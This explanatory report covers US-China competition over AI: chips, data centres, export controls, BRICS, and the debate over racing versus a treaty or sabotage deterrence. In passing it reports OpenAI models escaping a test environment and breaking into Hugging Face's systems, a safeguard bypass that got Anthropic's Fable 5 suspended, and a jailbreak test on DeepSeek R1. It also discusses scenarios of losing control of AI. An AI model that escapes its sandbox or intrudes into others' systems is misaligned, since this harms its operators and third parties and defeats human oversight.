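# US-China competition over AI and its effect on the technology race and global governance

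## The countries, the technology and the rivalry in brief

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the other's progress as a matter of national security. Their rivalry centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The United States restricts the sale of advanced computer chips to China. China restricts exports of minerals that electronics makers need, and backs its own chip and software industries with state money. The two countries also trade heavily, and their presidents met three times in 2026, with AI among the subjects. Other countries have a stake in the outcome too. BRICS, a group of eleven emerging economies that includes China, wants a larger say in how the world governs AI.

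### From chip to model

Building a frontier model requires AI chips, which perform a huge number of calculations at once and so suit the arithmetic inside a large model far better than ordinary processors do. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) attributes their scarcity mainly to the small number of companies that can make them and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a specialised component they depend on. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer, and its products account for over 60 per cent of the world's compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Nvidia relies mostly on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make its chips. The think tank CEPA notes that TSMC's chips underpin virtually every frontier model.

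The United States therefore depends partly on its partners for its strength in chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a layer-by-layer comparison of the two sides by the research firm Rhodium Group, assesses the United States together with partners including Taiwan, South Korea and the European Union, and finds that this bloc dominates semiconductors. South Korean firms hold about 85 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, and Dutch and Japanese firms supply machines essential to chip factories. China's main alternative is Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of AI chips and works with the manufacturer SMIC. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China is much stronger in raw materials and, by Rhodium Group's count, is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical minerals.

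The chips go into data centres, buildings that hold tens of thousands of them in one network, along with cooling equipment. NDTV's *The New AI Cold War* cites a 2025 analysis in which a single AI supercomputer used 200,000 chips, cost more than $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power, enough for 250,000 homes. CEPA puts the planned capacity of OpenAI's Stargate project at nearly seven gigawatts, more than twenty times as much. The United States is far ahead in building data centres. It hosts 5,427, but spending is a better guide because data centres vary in size. Rhodium Group found that American AI firms outspent their Chinese counterparts on data-centre infrastructure by ten to one in 2025, up from five to one in 2022 and 2023.

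China has the advantage in electricity. American data centres used more than Chinese ones in 2024, an estimated 184 to 231 terawatt-hours against 140. But as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* points out, China consumes about twice as much electricity overall as the United States, so it has a much larger power system to draw on. American builders also face slow permits and queues for grid connections. Rhodium Group concludes that the supply of good chips, rather than power, limits China's data centres.

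An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the long calculation that sets them. Software repeatedly gives the model a passage from an enormous body of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Developers then train the model further on worked examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers, so that it follows instructions, writes software or declines dangerous requests. More compute lets developers train larger models and run more failed experiments on the way to a good model. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters (those used in any one step), while Chinese developers remained at tens of billions for lack of compute. According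 to Rhodium Group, Chinese developers partly compensate with more efficient designs, chips rented abroad, smuggled chips and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

A finished model is a file, and its developer chooses how to release it. The leading American companies keep the file and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for abuse and cut customers off. Many Chinese developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone with enough compute can download, run and alter. Nobody can withdraw these models once they are published. American closed models are months ahead on the usual measures of performance. Among open models, Chinese ones lead in adoption, with 41 per cent of all downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, against 31 per cent for American models. Rhodium Group rates the two sides "at parity"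 in models because it considers adoption as well as performance. Users of a downloaded model still need chips, because every answer it gives takes compute.

### Who decides

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is formally responsible for writing American export controls (rules that forbid or license sales to certain countries or buyers) and granting the licences. But in November 2026 it issued a rule that other parts of the government had written. The rule covers remote access, the use of chips in another country over the internet. The Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, wrote it and directed its release, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly faulted Commerce for acting late against Megaspeed,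 a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Donald Trump then suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

Many in Congress want tighter rules. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed that Congress review licences for advanced chips, that the Commerce Department track chips after their sale, and that allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

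A few companies dominate the technology. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the frontier models. Government has begun to become involved in their decisions. In May 2026 Bessent disclosed that officials were consulting Google and OpenAI about release schedules, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Some time before August, an export-control shutdown suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 for all users, days after its launch, because someone had found a way round the model's safeguards.

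In China, the Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping sets the direction, and the State Council, the country's cabinet, turns it into plans. A 2017 national plan set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. The State Council's "AI+" programme of August 2025 aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70 per cent penetration across the economy by 2027. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles much of the work on factories and wireless networks. The Ministry of Commerce runs China's export controls. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for magnets made anywhere in the world with as little as 0.1 per cent of certain Chinese rare earths, then delayed them for a year as part of a trade truce. Officials debate such steps in private, so outsiders mostly infer policy from published plans, speeches and spending.

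King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* describes a Chinese national fund of about $138 billion for AI, chips and similar fields, alongside many more funds run by provincial governments and state-owned companies. Comparisons of private investment alone, such as the 23-to-1 ratio in America's favour that The Next Web (2026) reports, therefore probably overstate the difference in total resources.

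China's leading AI firms are commercial companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI develop models; Alibaba runs a cloud business and publishes the Qwen models, the most downloaded family on Hugging Face in 2025; Huawei makes chips, phones and network equipment. Their aims do not always match Beijing's. Xi publicly backed open-source AI in July 2026, yet some developers have moved to stricter licences because giving models away earns little. A single chip sale can depend on both governments as well as the companies. By May 2026 Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, but none had received any. According to Fudan University, the American licence terms, the attitude of China's regulators and whether the buyers wanted the chips were all still unsettled.

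### BRICS

BRICS takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. MY Bharat, an Indian government site, lists eleven members in 2026: those five plus Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). BRICS also has partner countries, a looser status than membership. Its *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025) names ten: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam.

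BRICS has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. The chair rotates each year, and the country holding it organises the group's work. India, the chair in 2026, held more than four hundred meetings in thirty cities, according to the summit text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a joint declaration (The Hitavada, *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration with consensus*, 2026). Iran and the UAE nearly blocked one that September over the conflict in West Asia, until back-channel talks produced wording both could accept. A BRICS declaration on AI therefore contains only what eleven quite different governments will sign, and the group has no body to enforce it.

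Several of those governments work closely with Washington. India belongs to the Quad, a security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia, and increasingly favours non-Chinese suppliers for its telecoms networks. Washington has required Gulf states to drop Chinese technology in exchange for frontier American AI, according to Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?*. That source is an asset manager's commentary, but Rhodium Group's reporting is consistent with it. Huawei reportedly tried to place small numbers of Ascend chips in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but the efforts fizzled under the threat of an American backlash. Friendly relations with Washington do not guarantee easy access to chips, though. The November rule on remote access also added licence requirements for advanced chips bound for Brazil and Indonesia, both BRICS members, and for Malaysia and Thailand,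 both BRICS partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Companies, economies and armed forces

Discussions of an "AI race" often conflate contests with different prizes. Companies compete for customers, and a company's closest rival may well be from the same country. Many buyers care little about nationality. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, nearly halved its internal AI spending through measures that included sending routine work to Chinese open-weight models. When OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face first turned to commercial models for help, but their safety limits blocked its requests. It contained the attack with an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Neither customer chose a model on the basis of nationality, though JPMorganChase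 argues, perhaps correctly, that companies' success will increasingly track their country's.

In economic terms, countries are competing for the productivity gains that come from diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use. A country with less advanced models could still gain more if its factories and hospitals adopted AI sooner. China's AI+ programme is based on that hope, and its manufacturing base gives it some support, since Chinese companies make up an estimated 63 per cent of the supply chain for humanoid robots. However, Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese internet company Tencent, argues that while top capability may matter little in consumer products, a more intelligent model means higher productivity and profit in business use. If so, having less advanced models will also hold back a country's wider economy.

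A three-month lead in AI may matter a lot to armed forces, which want faster decisions, better intelligence and stronger cyber operations, but it would mean almost nothing to a firm that buys AI for routine paperwork. Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws on its own. Rhodium Group argues that China cannot repair the flaws Mythos can find until Chinese models catch up. Zhou Hongyi, who heads the Chinese security company 360, calls the result "one-way transparency". After the two presidents met in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

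### Safety and governance

AI safety is the work of preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control. An accident is unintended harm. Misuse is deliberate harm by someone with access to a model, such as a criminal who uses it to attack a bank. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems was a small, recoverable case. Governments do not give these dangers equal attention. Bessent described the aim of talks with China in May 2026 as keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", which covers misuse by criminals and terrorists but not what the two states might do to each other.

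Global governance is the set of rules and bodies that reach across borders, such as treaties, technical standards and the work of the United Nations (UN). It can grow out of arrangements between two countries. The incident channel, a direct line for warning of serious AI incidents, might develop in this way. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the channel among the results of Xi's September visit.

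Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that since September 2026 the White House has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The "super intelligence chips" in American regulations are ordinary AI chips.

### Chronology

The dates for chip policy come from ABC News and Morrison Foerster. The dates for most of the talks come from Fudan University and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and the date of the Shenzhen meeting comes from Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

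- October 2022: The Biden administration requires licences for sales of certain advanced computing chips to China.
- May and November 2024: American and Chinese officials hold a first AI dialogue in Geneva on 14 May. In Lima in November the two presidents affirm human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- February 2025: DeepSeek's R1 model briefly matches the top American model, by The Next Web's account.
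- October 2025: Trump and Xi meet in South Korea and reach a trade deal that covers rare earths and American chipmakers, as described in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).
- January 2026: The Commerce Department moves to case-by-case review of licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China.
- 13–15 May 2026: Trump visits Beijing, and the two governments agree to resume their AI dialogue.
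- 12 September 2026: BRICS leaders adopt the New Delhi Declaration, as reported in Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026).
- 23–25 September 2026: Xi visits the United States, and the two governments agree to set up the incident channel.
- 19 November 2026: The American rule on remote access takes effect. Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.
- 3 December 2026: Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testifies before the Senate Banking Committee about the smuggling of chips into China.

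## The case for staying ahead of China

Many American officials and AI executives want the United States to lead China in AI by a wide margin. They disagree about how to do it, and some accept only part of the reasoning, but the fullest version of their argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI will bring decisive economic and military power.
2. Someone will build it, whatever the United States decides.
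3. An authoritarian state in front would be worse than a democracy in front, and harder to correct.
4. A lead buys time for safety work and strength in negotiation.
5. The United States should therefore widen its lead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought this argument to a wide audience in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, a self-published 165-page essay (Fortune, 2025). According to the chapter summaries in Bmann Consulting's *Article*, he expected superintelligence to give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and accused American developers of handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party through lax security. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes him telling an interviewer that the stakes included "whether liberal democracy survives". He also argued that a "healthy lead" would be decisive for safety, in a section included on an Aalborg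 University reading list.

The Trump administration relies mainly on the first premise. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) states a goal of "global dominance", on the reasoning that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses all five steps, and his essays contain the most developed version of the case.

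### Economic and military power

The White House expects AI to bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at the same time. Amodei goes further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for AI that matches Nobel prizewinners in every field. A state with 100 million such minds could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone production, weapons research and intelligence. He argues that a country just three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

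That is a forecast, but cyber operations already give it some support. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes that Firefox's developers, using the Mythos model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to attack American infrastructure before defenders there had a comparable tool. Anthropic also reports that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It thinks a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks, whereas a new warship takes years to build.

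Amodei wants the United States to have a wide lead over China in AI, not just match it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he argued that China could direct more talent and money to military uses than the United States and combine them with its large industrial base. Two countries with equally good models might therefore end up with very unequal armed forces.

The military motive does not depend on believing any of these forecasts. A defence planner who thinks decisive AI weapons are unlikely still has to weigh the money wasted by preparing for them unnecessarily against the risk of losing a war by being unprepared. The planner also cannot inspect the other side's best models. A government with no wish to dominate anyone can therefore reasonably spend heavily, but planners in Beijing can reason the same way.

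The claim that a lead would be *decisive* is harder to support. Aschenbrenner illustrated it with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology routed a large Iraqi army. But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons, and a country that can still retaliate after an attack is very hard to coerce. That protection would weaken if AI could find hidden missile submarines or blind the satellites that warn of a launch, but nobody has shown that it can. The size of the lead also matters. Amodei assumed a three-year gap in his comparison with swordsmen, whereas Anthropic described the American lead in model capability as "at least several months" in May 2026. Such a lead could matter a great deal in espionage and cyberattacks, where an operator can use a new model at once. It would matter less in a war that also depended on ships, missiles and factories.

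### Why it matters who leads

Amodei thinks the United States cannot avoid the dangers of advanced AI by choosing not to build it, because others could still do so. In an early 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". American companies can all slow down together, he said, because one law can bind them all, but no authority can bind the US and Chinese governments in the same way. He thought cooperation with Beijing was worth trying but unlikely to achieve much without compelling evidence that AI threatened both countries.

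His premise therefore assumes that no agreement is available. Some critics reply that describing AI as a national contest makes an agreement less likely. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this national security story helps to create the dangerous world it describes.

Advocates of staying ahead of China worry that an authoritarian government leading in AI could use it to entrench its rule. A dictator needs police, censors and soldiers, some of whom may refuse orders. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit by doing their work. The company points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. A government that no longer needed its citizens' cooperation would be much harder to remove. Advocates also fear that such a government would export its methods.

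Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. It says that only three of thirteen leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body. The test used a common technique for getting round safeguards, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The difference is large, but it concerns one 2025 model and its resistance to misuse, so it is weak evidence about how carefully either country would handle far more powerful systems.

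Amodei accepts that an American lead also does not guarantee that AI will serve democratic ends. He wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and an end to a loophole that lets agencies buy Americans' personal data in bulk. He also doubts that either governments or companies can safely control powerful AI without outside checks. The case for American leadership is therefore strongest if American courts, legislators and voters keep their power over whoever runs the technology.

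### Withholding chips or selling them

People who agree that America should lead disagree about what to sell to China, but they mostly agree about selling to friendly countries. Under the Action Plan, the United States would export its whole range of AI technology, from chips to applications and standards, to any country willing to join its "AI alliance". The White House reasoned that customers America turned away would buy from its rivals. Anthropic also supports such exports.

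Amodei would deny China both advanced chips and the machines that make them. He estimated in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Smugglers might hide a trade worth $1 billion, but could hardly hide one worth $100 billion. So if Washington enforced its controls well, China would not get enough chips, and only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Their lead might then last, because AI can help to design better AI. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told senators that among energy, talent and compute, China meaningfully lags only in compute.

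For the longer term, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, withhold them from adversaries, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join by meeting its standards, and he hopes the whole world eventually would. He says the aim is to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in medicine or science. The two are hard to separate in practice because hospitals and armies can use the same chips.

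Nvidia's Jensen Huang and David Sacks, who co-signed the Action Plan as the president's special adviser on AI, favour selling chips more widely. Sacks shares Amodei's goal. Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes him saying that America "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power. But supporters of wider sales define winning differently, as having most of the world's AI run on American technology. Programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips need to do extra work to switch to another maker's, so they tend to stay with Nvidia for the next generation. Each sale that America refuses gives Huawei a customer, along with money and experience it can use to improve its own chips and sell them elsewhere.

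Amodei partly agreed when Schneider put Nvidia's version of this argument to him. He said China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period for AI to fall between 2026 and 2030, so a strong Huawei in the late 2030s would come too late to matter. According to Analytics India Magazine, he said that spreading American technology may make sense in other industries, such as network equipment, but that AI is far more powerful.

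Much of the disagreement is about timing. If AI transforms military power by 2030, delaying China by a few years is worth more than Nvidia's market share. If the change takes decades, refusing to sell may mostly help Huawei. Selling to China also creates dependence only if Beijing permits it. Anthropic notes that China launched its big domestic chip programmes before the American controls began, and in May 2026 Chinese regulators had still not decided how to treat the H200. Moreover, a customer who owns a chip can keep training models on it after relations sour, while a provider can cut off rented chips at once. The argument for dependence is therefore more convincing for third countries, or for rented compute, than for chips sold to China.

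Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia profits from selling chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who want them. Trump has not settled the argument. In January 2026 he eased the ban on selling H200 chips to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amodei said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). In November the Trump administration tightened the rules on remote access.

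### What a lead would buy

One supposed benefit of a lead is leverage. Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead, because Washington then has more to offer and to withhold. In a speech on 10 November 2026, before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compete while exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

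Trump has drawn a different conclusion from the same lead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said on 26 September, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Two days earlier he had said of superintelligence that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Leverage over China is useful only if the US president wants something from China. It may also discourage China's leaders from making a deal if they suspect that an agreement would keep their country in second place.

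The other benefit of a lead is time for safety work. Amodei told Schneider that if America were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that making its systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, any pause would put China ahead. For this to work, the lead must be longer than the safety work takes, and a six-month pause could use up all of a lead measured in months. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, if Washington tightens its controls and stops Chinese developers copying American models. Researchers must also know how to use the extra time, and American companies must slow down together, since one that paused alone would lose ground to its domestic rivals.

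To address that last problem, Amodei proposes compulsory outside testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He rejects the objection that such rules would make America lose its lead. In a statement on American AI leadership, he argued that filling Chinese data centres with American chips was a bigger risk than a state law that applied only to the largest companies.

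Someone with authority must then decide to use the time a lead provides. In September 2026 Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly backed the idea. Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed the warnings on "negative forces", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). On 26 September he said the country would not be "putting on brakes", citing its large lead over China as a reason. Trump treated the lead as something the country would lose by slowing down, although by Amodei's logic a large lead is what allows it to slow down.

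Supporters of staying ahead have several replies. Trump says that winning would itself help to address the risks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The Action Plan suggests one way this might happen. The leading country meets new dangers first, in its own models, and can study them before its adversaries have the same capabilities. That is a real advantage, but the country still has to act on what it finds. Amodei makes a more modest case, telling Schneider that his plan was a guess and "may be futile", but that without a lead there would be no good options. This is a reasonable defence of having a lead, but it gives no reason to expect that a government will use it to improve safety, and Trump has named no size of lead at which he would slow down.

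How a country gets ahead also matters. Amodei acknowledges that speeding up American development leaves less time for care, and prefers to hold China back. He told the news site Axios that cutting off China's chips "gives us the time and the buffer" to deal with the dangers properly, Finviz reports. On the Effective Altruism Forum, chanamessinger draws a similar distinction about Aschenbrenner's plan, arguing that protecting secrets adds little risk, while racing to stay technologically ahead brings back the dangers that the lead was supposed to avoid. The Action Plan combines both approaches, calling for tighter export controls as well as lighter regulation, faster permits and rapid construction of data centres.

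## The case that the race itself is the danger

The case for staying ahead assumes that the winner would gain something. Some critics disagree, arguing that if nobody can control superintelligence, whoever builds it first loses along with everyone else. Others expect rivals to sabotage any country that came close to building it. Still others think that talk of a race helps to create one. These arguments are independent of one another and lead to different policies.

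### If the winner loses too

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the advocates of racing two assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act mainly to survive. The advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could copy or obstruct gradual progress, and it would have to defeat nuclear retaliation. They then work out what else would be true if both assumptions held.

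Beijing would have to treat an American project near completion as a threat to its survival. It might respond with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping that Washington would not answer with nuclear weapons. Better American secrecy would not remove the danger, because if China could not keep up by stealing the research, an attack might be its only way to avoid defeat. China might hold off if it expected to win, but the race would then be too close for either side to spare time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

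A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. A sudden jump in capability would leave little time to test safeguards, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the risk of losing control, but they argue that anyone who expects AI to be a decisive weapon should also expect that risk to be higher and its consequences worse. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people running it enormous power over their own country. That would make a coup easier, and it weakens the main reason for preferring an American victory.

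A government could accept all this and still race because it fears the other side will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, as their text describes them, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

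Suppose Washington puts the chance that Beijing will hold back at *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to Washington and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9. Washington therefore needs little trust in Beijing, but this result depends heavily on the prize for racing alone, which is 2 here. If the prize is 9, *p* must be above 1/2. If it is above 10, Washington should race even if it is certain that Beijing will hold back, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has measured these payoffs. A president who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" puts the prize very high, while one who expects the winner to lose control puts it near zero.

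Fear of extinction may not be enough to stop a government from building a dangerous AI system. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. If those leaders think being at China's mercy is as bad as extinction, they will build the system. An agreement has to lower the chance they assign to China building one.

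Both governments would also have to believe in the danger. *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Two months earlier, China had dismissed similar American warnings as "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) concludes that campaigners still have to frighten China as well as the sceptics at home.

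Some company leaders have said that they would stop if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, records such a statement from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in January 2026. A month later, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. These statements are what one would expect from people in a trust dilemma, but they are also easy to make while nobody else is stopping.

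The argument has less force for someone who expects AI to improve gradually. That person can want an American lead for ordinary economic and military reasons, and Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. In practice the two are hard to separate, because several leading companies say their goal is to build AI that surpasses humans at every mental task.

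### A treaty to stop

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and the public firmly supported going ahead. The statement soon had more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The first signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The statement did not explain how to enforce a ban.

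Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, tried to fill that gap with a draft treaty and commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would cap the total number of operations, the individual calculations that chips perform, used in training.

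| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval, monitoring and techniques from an approved list |
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Holding computing power above that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) | Only in monitored facilities |

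These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek's R1, a model from early 2025, took roughly four times the maximum computing power they would permit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train larger ones.

A limit on compute would not work for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After two years, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, more than R1 used. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to check. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Governments would watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

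An executive council would run the system, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only when both agreed, and either could veto its technical staff. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. A country that kept working towards superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then measures to disrupt its project. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had years of success in making AI do what its developers intend.

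Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create powers that governments could abuse. They argue that the present course carries a worse risk of abuse, since it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. They also admit that no government is ready to sign, and propose working towards the treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building measures.

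Delay would make dangerous AI harder to control. The draft treaty is designed to prevent anyone from training dangerous models. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research itself, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would require far more intrusive inspections. The Chinese developer Zhipu already wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. If Zhipu succeeds, the treaty's 2025 terms will be too weak.

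### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, express little faith in a voluntary halt. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and that each side would suspect the other of secret work. They expect fear of sabotage to restrain both countries instead. If a state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would damage the project before it was finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate.

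Deterrence through sabotage works only if states can see a rival's bid for superintelligence coming. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack crosses an unmistakable line and that AI has no equivalent. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also doubts that great powers could recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the scheme depends on observation, which is harder than its inventors acknowledge.

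Katzke and Futerman offer a partial answer, although they prefer an agreement to threats. They argue that a superintelligence project could hardly stay secret, because its electricity use, supply chains and staff would reveal it. This is persuasive about whether a large project exists, but much less so about how close it is to success. From outside, a data centre that serves millions of customers can look much like one that is training a dangerous model, so a government may strike too early or too late.

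The sabotage must also do enough damage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether it could deny a rival progress. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can restart a wrecked run, and a large country can spread its chips over many sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that sabotage would slow AI development but could not stop it permanently. The paper still counts the slowdown in favour of deterrence, because it would affect both countries, whereas a race speeds both up. But a delay is useful only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer or to negotiate.

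Finally, the conflict has to stay small. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on a ladder of responses, from spying and covert sabotage to physical attacks on data centres. They also want data centres placed far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. But *Against racing to AGI* notes that better defences against hackers and other saboteurs could make matters worse by leaving missiles as the only option. MIRI adds that the stakes and uncertainty are so great that leaders' calculations could change suddenly.

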